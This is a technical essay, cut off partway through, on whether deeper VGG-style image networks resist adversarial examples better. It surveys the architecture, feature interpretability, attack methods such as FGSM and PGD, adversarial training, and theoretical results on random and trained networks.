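# Depth and adversarial robustness in VGG-style image networks

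## VGG networks, decision boundaries and the claim about depth

VGG networks are convolutional neural networks that sort photographs into classes. They are named after the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford, where Simonyan and Zisserman developed them. Their paper, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), measured how depth affects accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They built a series of networks by stacking layers of very small filters, and found that accuracy improved significantly with 16 to 19 layers with weights.

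VGG-16 and VGG-19 fail on photographs altered to fool them, even when the alteration is too small to notice, so their accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show how well they resist such changes. Researchers disagree about how depth affects this resistance. Some expect a deeper network to be harder to fool because its later layers respond to parts and objects rather than raw pixels. Others expect it to be easier to fool because each extra layer can amplify a small change.

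### The architecture

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image or the output of the previous layer. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum. The sums from one filter form a channel, a map of how strongly that filter's pattern occurs in each place. A function called ReLU then sets every negative value to zero.

VGG-16 takes an image of 224×224 pixels with three colour values per pixel and passes it through 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. Every filter covers 3×3 positions and moves one position at a time. Each block ends with a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in every 2×2 square and so halves the height and width of the map. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input. The last of them produces a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and the softmax function converts these scores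 into probabilities. The "16" counts only the layers with weights, which excludes the pooling layers.

| Stage | Layers with weights | Channels or units | Map size (positions) | Parameters (millions) | Receptive field at last layer (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2 | 64 | 224×224 | 0.04 | 5 |
| Block 2 | 2 | 128 | 112×112 | 0.22 | 14 |
| Block 3 | 3 | 256 | 56×56 | 1.48 | 40 |
| Block 4 | 3 | 512 | 28×28 | 5.90 | 92 |
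| Block 5 | 3 | 512 | 14×14 | 7.08 | 196 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 4,096; 4,096; 1,000 | none | 123.64 | whole image |

The total is about 138 million parameters. About 103 million of them are weights in the first fully connected layer, which connects 7×7×512 = 25,088 inputs to 4,096 units. As a result, VGG-11 and VGG-19 differ greatly in number of layers and amount of computation but only slightly in number of parameters. MMClassification, an open-source library of image classifiers, lists 132.86 million parameters for VGG-11 and 143.67 million for VGG-19, a difference of 8%, while the computation for one image rises from 7.63 to 19.67 billion operations.

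The argument for small filters is that a stack of them can cover the same region of the input as one larger filter with fewer weights. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can influence it. In one 3×3 layer, this region is 3×3. Adding a second 3×3 layer extends it to 5×5, because the outer positions in each unit's window depend on inputs one step further out. A third layer extends it to 7×7, the same as a single layer of 7×7 filters. If every layer has C input channels and C output channels, the single layer needs 7×7×C×C = 49C² weights, while the stack of three needs 3×(3×3×C×C) = 27C². The stack also applies ReLU three times instead of once, so it can compute functions that the single layer cannot.

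Over the whole network the patch grows much faster, because pooling spreads the positions apart. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the size for a plain stack as

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

where kₗ is the filter width of layer l and sₗ its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. In the first block of VGG-16 each convolution adds 2 pixels, which gives 5, and pooling adds 1. Neighbouring positions now lie two pixels apart, so each convolution in the second block adds 4. The increments continue at 8, 16 and 32, and the last convolutional layer reaches 196 pixels out of 224. The final pooling brings the figure to 212.

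The size of the theoretical receptive field overstates how much of the image a unit uses, because pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the unit than pixels at the rim. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and that the effective receptive field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

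VGG is long out of date as an image classifier. MMClassification lists VGG-19 at 72.41% accuracy on ImageNet, against 68.75% for VGG-11, and later designs such as ResNet, which adds shortcut connections around layers, overtook both within a few years. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2019 that VGG-16 needs 27 times the computation of MobileNet, a compact network, for slightly better accuracy. People still use VGG as a feature extractor. They take a trained network, discard its last layer and feed the remaining output to a small classifier for a new task, as Simonyan and Zisserman already did. Some medical imaging work still reuses pre-trained networks in this way, and *Comparative Performance Analysis of Transformer-Based Pre-Trained Models for Detecting Keratoconus Disease* (2024) includes both VGG-16 and VGG-19 among the models it compares on an eye disease. VGG is also convenient for experiments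 because it has no shortcuts or parallel branches, so an experimenter can add or remove layers without redesigning the rest of the network.

### What the layers respond to

The usual description of the feature hierarchy is edges in the early layers, textures in the middle layers and objects in the late layers. Much of it goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which studied an eight-layer network that predates VGG. Zeiler and Fergus ran photographs through the network, picked one channel in one layer, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. Pooling discards the positions of the values it keeps, so they recorded those positions during the forward run and used them to reverse the pooling. The result is a picture of the structure in the photograph that activated the channel.

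They did this for the nine strongest responses of each channel they examined. Layer 2 responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh and to text, layer 4 to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) applied the same technique to a VGG network.

Viewers have to name what pictures of this kind show. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, scored each unit instead. They marked the image regions where it responds most strongly and measured how well those regions overlap with regions that have a known label, such as "red", "striped" or "car". They also had human raters check descriptions of units in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. In its first layer, the raters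 accepted 57 of 96 units as interpretable, including 36 for colours and 2 for objects. In the fifth, they accepted 194 of 256, including 12 for colours and 114 for objects.

The best counts for VGG-16 itself come from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which scored the units of a VGG-16 trained to classify photographs into 365 kinds of scene against 1,825 concepts. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and 22 object parts. Two layers earlier, units matched 28 object classes and 25 parts, so matches to whole objects peaked in the last layer and matches to parts slightly earlier. The threshold for a match was low, since the overlap between a unit's active region and the concept had only to exceed 4% of their combined area. The labels are still informative. One unit with a 9% overlap for aeroplanes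 separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy, although the training data had no label for aeroplanes.

Bau and colleagues also checked that the network uses these units. They set the 20 most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero. The network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy over all 365 scene types changed by less than one percentage point.

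Many published pictures of what a neuron responds to are made by a program that starts with noise and adjusts it until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. These pictures deserve more suspicion than those based on photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which such pictures show an arbitrary image, such as the Mona Lisa, while behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They also found that ordinary networks process the optimised pictures along largely different paths from natural images. Their criticism applies less to Zeiler and Fergus or to Bau and colleagues, who used real photographs. But photographs may not reveal everything a neuron responds to. One that responds to aeroplanes in ordinary pictures may also respond to a pattern that no ordinary picture contains, and attackers look for such patterns.

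### Boundaries and margins in two dimensions

A classifier scores each class and outputs the one with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. For VGG-16, this boundary lies in a space of 224×224×3 = 150,528 dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to define the terms.

Suppose a classifier takes a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and outputs whichever of two classes scores higher. Class A scores 3x₁ + 4x₂ and class B always scores 10, so the decision boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. At (3, 2), A scores 17, so the classifier outputs A, and the score margin (the gap between the correct class and the runner-up) is 7.

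The input margin is the distance from the point to the boundary, and it depends on how we measure distance. In the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line distance, the nearest boundary point is (2.16, 0.88), at a distance of 1.4. In the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any one coordinate. Lowering both coordinates by 1 reaches the boundary at (2, 1), so the ℓ∞ margin is 1.

The two kinds of margin are related by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch a change in its input. Here the gap between the two scores changes by at most 5 for every unit of ℓ2 distance, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. Closing a gap of 7 therefore takes a move of at least 7/5 = 1.4. In general, the input margin is at least the score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the score gap. A confident network need not be robust, because multiplying both scores by ten raises the score margin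 to 70 and the Lipschitz constant to 50 without moving the boundary.

Now suppose the boundary is curved, with class A winning inside a circle of radius 5 around the origin and a score gap of 25 − x₁² − x₂². The circle has curvature 1/5, compared with zero for a straight line. At (3, 0) the gap is 16 and its local slope is 6, so treating the boundary as flat gives an estimated distance of 16/6, or about 2.7, while the true distance is 2. When a boundary is curved, estimates based on the local slope can be wrong, and the boundary may also be close in many directions.

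### Adversarial examples and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall length of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many. The two are not interchangeable in high dimensions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 input values of VGG-16 by 1/255, a single step of an 8-bit image, has an ℓ∞ size of only 1/255 but an ℓ2 length of about 1.5.

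Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest standard attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. The gradient of the training loss J tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it makes the correct answer less likely. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

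where x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. In the straight-line example this lowers both coordinates by ε and reaches the boundary at exactly ε = 1, which is the best any ℓ∞ attack can do there. An ℓ2 version, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes, steps along the gradient itself after scaling it to a fixed length.

A single straight step wastes much of its budget when the decision boundary is curved. The same survey cites an ImageNet experiment in which FGSM's error rate stayed between roughly 63% and 69% as the budget increased sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back within the budget whenever it goes outside. It often starts from a random point within the budget and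 may try several starts.

FGSM and PGD search for an error within a fixed limit on the size of the change, while DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change that causes an error. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat around the current point, steps to where that flat boundary would be, and repeats until the label changes. Carlini-Wagner minimises a combined penalty on the size of the change and any lead the correct class still has, and searches for the best balance between the two. It is slower than DeepFool but usually finds smaller changes.

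AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that researchers run so that their results are comparable. It contains two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the smallest change to the image that causes a misclassification, and one that queries the network's output without using gradients.

All of these methods can err only by overestimating robustness. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. The distance DeepFool reports is therefore an upper bound on the input margin. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and it is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under a perfect attack with the same budget. When two networks of different depth are tested with a weak attack, one may score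 higher only because its adversarial examples are harder to find.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

Standard training uses only unaltered images. Adversarial training attacks the images anew at each step, using the network's current weights, then adjusts those weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues counted the losses on clean and attacked images equally. Later practice mostly replaces their single FGSM step with PGD, so the network trains on images closer to the worst case within the perturbation budget.

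"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared training on adversarial and random perturbations using MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable. A network with standard training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, and adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had little effect, with an error of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Random changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum, so they are a poor substitute for the changes an attacker picks to add up.

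The 17.9% is an error rate against FGSM, however, and a network can learn to resist one attack without moving its decision boundary farther from the images. This is called gradient masking. The gradients near an image become flat or point the wrong way, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist close by. An attacker who can read the network's weights (a white-box attack) should do at least as well as one who cannot (a black-box attack), so the usual sign of masking is that black-box attacks work better. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports this pattern in networks trained on FGSM images and attributes it to gradient masking. Adding a random step before the gradient step exposed some of the weakness.

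The original experiment may show a trace of this. Images that Goodfellow and colleagues made on the undefended network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained network, slightly more than images made with the trained network's own gradients. The gap is small but suspicious, because attacks that use a network's own gradients should normally cause more error.

### The claim about depth and its opposite

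People who expect depth to make a network more robust to adversarial attacks usually rely on one of three arguments, and one of these can be right even if another is wrong.

The most general argument is that a deeper network can compute more complicated functions, so it can bend its decision boundary around the data and keep it well away from every image. Goodfellow and colleagues defended deep networks with a version of this argument. They pointed out that a network with hidden layers, unlike a linear model, can stay constant around each training point and still give different points different labels. Their argument relies on the universal approximation theorem, under which a single hidden layer suffices if it is wide enough, so it gives no reason to prefer 19 layers to 11. That would require showing that a deeper network can represent the right function with fewer parameters, and that training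 finds this function, even though the standard training objective does not require a boundary far from the data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, treats representation and training as separate problems, with approximation theory covering only the first.

The argument from abstraction is closer to what makes VGG networks attractive. If late layers respond to wheels and faces, they must have dropped a good deal of pixel detail, and a change confined to that detail should disappear before it reaches them. VGG-16's first block expands the 150,528 input values to 3.2 million, but only 25,088 remain by the end of the fifth block, and the next layer outputs 4,096, so the network must discard some information. We cannot tell from these counts whether the discarded information includes the directions an attacker would choose. Goodfellow and colleagues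 were sceptical. Researchers had used distance between convolutional features to approximate how different two images look, but this approximation fails for adversarial examples, since two images that look identical can land in different classes.

The third argument concerns pooling. A max-pooling layer outputs the same value wherever the maximum is in its 2×2 square, which removes some of the effect of small shifts, and five such layers should produce considerable invariance. Zeiler and Fergus measured something like this in their eight-layer network, where small shifts and changes of scale altered the first layer's output dramatically and the top layer's much less, though the output was not generally stable under rotation. Invariance to shifts is a different property from resistance to attack. Moving a photograph by one pixel can change individual pixel values by far more than any usual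 ℓ∞ budget, while an adversarial change stays within the budget and need not resemble a shift at all. Pooling also gives no protection in the worst case, since an attacker who raises all four values in a square by 0.1 raises their maximum by 0.1.

The argument for the opposing claim is that each layer takes the previous layer's output, including any change caused by an attacker, and may amplify that change. If each of sixteen layers amplified it by a factor of 1.5, the total could exceed 650. But depth compounds shrinking as well as amplification, and sixteen layers with a factor of 0.9 would reduce the change to less than a fifth of its original size. The factors are also worst cases, and multiplying them can overstate the total effect because the change that one layer amplifies most may not become the change that the next layer amplifies most.

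Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation of fragility in which depth plays little part. If an attacker changes each input to a weighted sum by ε in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows with n even though the change to each input stays the same size. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and changes of 1/255, the sum moves by about 6. On this view, networks built from ReLU layers inherit the problem because they behave in a largely linear way over short distances. The MNIST results fit this explanation. At the same budget of 0.25, a linear softmax classifier with no hidden layers got 99.9% of FGSM images wrong, against 89.4% for the network with hidden layers. The deeper model's true advantage may be even smaller, because FGSM is exact on a two-class linear model but only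 approximate on a network with hidden layers.

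## Mathematical results on depth

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead attributed them to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. If that is right, and if depth adds flexibility, deeper networks could be more robust. Later theorems address depth directly, but nearly all concern networks with random weights or weights that training has barely changed.

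### Limits for linear and quadratic classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues studied two-class classifiers that choose the class by the sign of a single number f(x). They defined robustness as the average ℓ2 input margin over the data and looked for an upper limit on it that holds however the classifier was trained.

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the limit takes a few lines to derive. The distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors. Then |f(x)| equals f(x) on the first class and −f(x) on the second, so its average is half the difference between the two classes' average scores. That half-difference is ½ w·(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average images of the classes. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives

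robustness ≤ ½ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖.

The limit on robustness loosens in proportion to the classifier's error rate. An accurate linear classifier cannot be robust when the two classes have nearly the same average image, as photographs of varied objects often do.

For a quadratic classifier, f(x) = xᵀAx, the limit on robustness depends on products of pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. Let C₁ and C₂ be the matrices of average pairwise products in the two classes. If the classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors, its robustness is at most 2√(½K‖C₁ − C₂‖∗), where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values and K measures the imbalance in size between A's largest positive and most negative eigenvalues (K = 1 when they are equal in size). Two classes can have the same average image but different pairwise products, so the quadratic limit can be high even when the linear limit is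 close to zero.

### The four-pixel example

In one example, images have 2×2 pixels, with x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right. Images in the first class contain a vertical line, and images in the second contain a horizontal one. Line pixels have the value 1 and the others 0, except that every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second.

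A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using only brightness. The function ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − 1 equals 2a on every vertical image and −2a on every horizontal one. Its gradient has length 1, so its robustness is 2a, equal to the limit for linear classifiers. At a = 0.05, an invisible brightness shift of length 0.1 changes the label.

The quadratic classifier x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ detects the direction of the line. It factorises as (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), which is 1 for vertical images and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever the value of a. The label changes only if one factor reaches zero, which requires two diagonally opposite pixels to become equal. Those pixels differ by 1 in every image, so the smallest attack moves each by ½, a change of length 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. This is about seven times the linear classifier's robustness, and a change of this size visibly damages the line.

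Both classifiers have perfect accuracy, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. However, the example was built with one feature that is easy to disturb and one that is hard to disturb, and the hard one was chosen by hand; nothing in particular would lead a training algorithm to choose it.

### What happened with trained classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues then trained support vector machines, which place the boundary between classes to leave a wide margin and can use a function called a kernel to make that boundary curved. The classifiers had to distinguish 4s from 5s in MNIST, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. The researchers scaled each image vector to length 1. Raising the degree of a polynomial kernel, or reducing the width of a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, makes the classifier more flexible.

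| Classifier | MNIST test error | MNIST robustness | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

Robustness rises fourfold from the least to the most flexible classifier on the digits but hardly changes on the photographs. The quadratic classifier is slightly less robust than the linear one on the photographs, even though it makes fewer errors. For scale, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class is 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

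Those distances also show how weak the quadratic limit is. A classifier that labels every training image correctly must change its label somewhere between each image and the nearest image of the other class, so its robustness on the training images cannot exceed 0.72 for the digits or 0.39 for the photographs. The quadratic limit, before any allowance for errors, is 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, so it adds nothing to this simpler bound. The linear limits of 0.14 and 0.06 are far more informative.

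Extending the argument to deep networks requires an inequality that converts a score into a distance from the decision boundary, as |f(x)|/‖w‖ does for linear classifiers. Such an inequality exists for piecewise linear functions, including ReLU networks, but its constant depends on how gently the function slopes near the boundary. That slope depends on the weights and cannot be determined from the number of layers. Fawzi and colleagues left the derivation of a depth-based limit on robustness to future work, and in their measurements VGG-16 and VGG-19 were about equally robust.

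Even a high upper limit on the robustness of deep networks would show only that robust ones may exist. A ReLU network of any depth can reproduce the brightness classifier exactly, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and the robustness of that network is again 2a.

### Why random networks have adversarial examples

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so mathematicians can analyse the network without knowing anything about the data. Most of the theorems below apply to a fully connected ReLU network with no bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums) and one output, whose sign gives the class.

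Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and as a consequence f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. Suppose the network is also nearly linear around x, so that the gradient stays almost the same over a short distance. A step u then changes the output by about ∇f(x)·u. The shortest step that brings the output to zero goes along the gradient, downhill if f(x) is positive and uphill if it is negative, and has length

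|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

The estimated distance from an image x to the decision boundary, divided by the length of the image, is |∇f(x)·x| / (‖∇f(x)‖‖x‖), the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the image. With random weights, the gradient's direction is almost unrelated to the image, and two unrelated directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size. The boundary therefore lies at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, which shrinks relative to the length of the image as the number of pixels grows.

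For VGG's 224×224×3 input, 1/√d is about 0.0026. If the typical pixel value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a step of that relative length changes each pixel by about a third of one 8-bit level. Fawzi and colleagues measured a relative distance of 0.003 for trained VGG networks, which is close to 0.0026, but the theorems leave a constant unspecified, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The difficult part of the proof is showing that the network is nearly linear, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, avoided proving this in full. They assumed a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before, and showed that the gradient has at least a certain length throughout a ball around the image. Following the gradient therefore flips the output's sign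 within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. VGG-16 violates the assumption in its first layer, whose output is far larger than its input.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) removed the requirement that layers narrow with depth. They showed that only a small share of the units switch on or off when the input moves a short distance, so the gradient barely changes and the network is close to linear. Their theorem allows a wide range of layer widths, provided the depth is fixed and no layer is too narrow compared with the widest.

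*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) also removes the upper limit on width and extends the result from ReLU to a broad class of activation functions. Montanari and Wu needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the direction the attack uses. Their result rules out the possibility, left open by the earlier theorems, that extremely wide networks resist the attack.

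These results give upper bounds on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a lower bound for infinitely wide random networks, a distance within which there is probably no boundary.

### How far the theorems are from VGG's size

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem gives a rough estimate for VGG-16 if its convolutional structure is ignored. The size of the guaranteed perturbation, relative to the image, is roughly 1/√d times a constant raised to the number of hidden layers. For VGG-16, 1/√d is about 0.0026. The paper does not give the constant's value, but if it were only 1.5, the network's 15 hidden layers would multiply 0.0026 by 438, and the perturbation would have a larger norm than the image.

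VGG-16 is even further from meeting the condition on width. The proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is another unspecified constant. With C = 1 and VGG-16's dimensions, this minimum has more than 8,000 digits, while the network's narrowest hidden layer has 4,096 units.

The theorem shows that, at any fixed depth, the decision boundary gets relatively closer as the number of input dimensions increases. It does not show that deeper networks are more robust. The constant grows with depth because each step of the proof loosens the bound, and the true distance to the boundary could stay the same or shrink while the guarantee gets weaker.

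### What extreme depth does

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the assumption of fixed depth matters. If a network has at least d³ hidden layers, and they are suitably wide, then with probability at least 0.9 its output is almost the same for every input of a given length. All such inputs get the same label, so there are no adversarial examples, but the network is useless as a classifier. For VGG's input, d³ is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵.

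The cause is visible in what one wide random ReLU layer does to the angle θ between two inputs. On average, the new angle θ′ satisfies

cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

Two images at right angles are about 71° apart after the first layer and, if we apply the formula repeatedly, about 23° apart after the fifteenth. Two images 0.01 radians apart, however, are still more than 0.0098 radians apart after fifteen layers. A random network of VGG's depth therefore pulls different images together while leaving a small perturbation nearly intact. The argument from abstraction requires small changes to vanish and differences between objects to survive. If a trained network behaves that way, the behavior is a result of training.

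Between fixed depth and d³ layers there is a gap, and Bartlett and colleagues say they do not know how sensitivity changes across it.

Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, studied the total area of the boundary in infinitely wide random networks with inputs on a sphere. Here the boundary is the set of inputs for which the output equals a chosen value. For sufficiently regular activation functions, its expected area is proportional to s^(L/2), where L is the depth and s depends on the activation function. A layer pushes two nearly identical inputs apart if s is above 1 and draws them together if s is below 1.

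With s = 1.2, sixteen layers multiply the expected area of the boundary by about 4.3, and with s = 0.8 they reduce it to about a sixth. If the area grows exponentially on a sphere of fixed size, the boundary has to fold or break into many pieces, and one would expect depth to bring it closer to most inputs. ReLU has s = 1, so the expected area does not change with depth. This result does not support the idea that adding ReLU layers automatically crumples the boundary, but area is not the same as curvature, and neither gives the boundary's distance from a particular image.

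The constant boundary area is an average over random networks, so it can be consistent with the nearly constant output of extremely deep networks. Most of these networks could have little or no boundary while a few have a great deal.

### Initialisation and lazy training

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, found that depth can appear to help or hurt depending on the scale of the starting weights. Their measure of sensitivity is

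P(f, ε) = E ‖∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x̂)‖₂,

where x̂ is a random point within distance ε of the image x, and the average runs over images, random points and random weights. A larger value means worse robustness. No attacker appears in this definition. For a network with one output, the measure is essentially the average length of the gradient times a fixed factor, and at VGG's input size a change in the worst direction moves the output almost 500 times as far as a typical random change of the same length.

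The result for deep networks assumes lazy training, in which the network is so wide that it can fit the training data while each weight barely moves from its random starting value. The many tiny changes add up to the right outputs, but the hidden units still respond to nearly the same patterns as before training. Results about the random network therefore carry over to the trained one, which makes the mathematics tractable.

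Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the starting weights. ReLU discards about half of the squared size of the signal in each layer. He initialisation compensates by giving the weights a variance of 2/m, where m is the number of inputs to the unit. LeCun initialisation uses 1/m and lets the signal shrink. The third, neural tangent kernel (NTK) initialisation, treats the hidden layers as He does but scales the first and last layers differently. For He, the upper limit on P(f, ε)/ε is, up to a constant factor,

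√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d),

with L layers of width m, d inputs and o outputs. For LeCun, the same expression is multiplied by (1/√2)^(L−2). Depth therefore improves the limit exponentially under LeCun and worsens it polynomially under He and NTK.

The harm from depth under He initialisation disappears when the width is much larger than L³. For a network with VGG's input and output sizes and a width of 4,096, the expression rises from 0.36 with 11 layers to about 4 with 16 and 7.6 with 19. At a width of 65,536, it stays between 0.08 and 0.09 at all three depths. These are upper limits, so the increase at a width of 4,096 does not prove that the deeper network is more sensitive. An earlier limit that Zhu and colleagues list for comparison grows exponentially with depth under NTK initialisation, while theirs grows polynomially for the same networks, so the difference comes from the proofs.

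I would put little weight on the apparent benefit under LeCun initialization. Without bias terms, a LeCun network is a He network with every weight divided by √2. With 16 layers, this divides the output by 256 but doesn't change its sign, so both networks have the same decision boundary before training. The gradient and the score that an attacker has to overcome are both 256 times smaller, but the measure only takes the gradient into account.

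Zhu and colleagues also trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers on MNIST. As they predicted, sensitivity rose with depth under He initialization and fell under LeCun initialization. This supports their theory of sensitivity, but it does not show whether the decision boundary moved. Testing that would have required dividing sensitivity by the score margin or attacking the networks.

### Batch normalisation

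Common later versions of the original VGG networks add batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs using their size across a batch of images. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that batch normalisation can make a network's worst-case sensitivity grow exponentially with depth, even when no weight matrix can stretch its input.

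One construction uses two almost identical batches. In the first, some columns of numbers are exact combinations of others, and in the second, a tiny change breaks this dependence. With suitably chosen weights, each normalisation enlarges the deviation in the second batch, while the first batch never develops one. After enough layers, the two outputs are far apart.

The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. It also assumes that the network normalises with statistics from the current batch, whereas a deployed network normally uses averages stored during training. Soleymani and colleagues tested a prediction on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Noise that broke the dependence between an image's rows and columns lowered accuracy much more than equally strong noise that preserved it. This makes the mechanism more plausible in trained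 networks, but random noise is a weak substitute for an adversarial attack.

### From random weights to a trained VGG

VGG has 1,000 outputs, while these random networks have one. This difference matters less than it seems to, because the gap between any two class scores is also a single number, and its sign shows which class scores higher. In a random network, that gap behaves like the single output in the theorems, and an attacker needs to reverse the sign of only one of the 999 gaps between the correct class and the others. Convolution is a more serious difference, because it reuses the same weights across the image. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that their result extends to convolutional networks but did not prove it.

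Training is the largest difference between the networks in these results and a trained VGG-16. Lazy training leaves hidden units close to their random starting responses, so it poorly describes a trained VGG-16, in which Bau and colleagues found specialised units. Zhu and colleagues noted in 2022 that most theory outside the lazy regime covers only two-layer networks, and their own result outside that regime has the same limit. Di Lillo and colleagues warn that training may change the geometry they describe.

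The random-network theorems are still a useful starting point because they show that adversarial examples can exist before training, without a flawed dataset or a badly learned feature. To eliminate them, training would have to move the decision boundary away from the images. Whether it does depends partly on the bias of gradient descent, meaning which of the many networks that fit the data it tends to produce.

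Daniely and Schacham trained fully connected networks with 2 to 8 layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, scaling the images so that ‖x‖/√d equals 1. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. This is a small piece of evidence that adversarial distances in trained networks are of the same order as the theory gives for random weights.

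Bartlett and colleagues' random networks are fragile because they stay nearly linear, but the researchers leave open whether trained networks do too. An experimenter can check this for VGG-16 by dividing the gap between two class scores by the length of that gap's gradient and comparing the result with the distance at which an attack changes the label.

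## Mathematical results on margin and smoothness

The theorems about random weights stop applying once training has changed the weights substantially. Other results hold for any weights because they use the trained network's score margin at an image and the Lipschitz constant of its scores. Together these give a distance within which no adversarial example can exist. Depth affects this distance through the Lipschitz constant, which researchers usually bound by multiplying one factor per layer.

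### A guaranteed radius

Let L be the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the function that turns an image into its vector of class scores before softmax. A perturbation δ then moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖.

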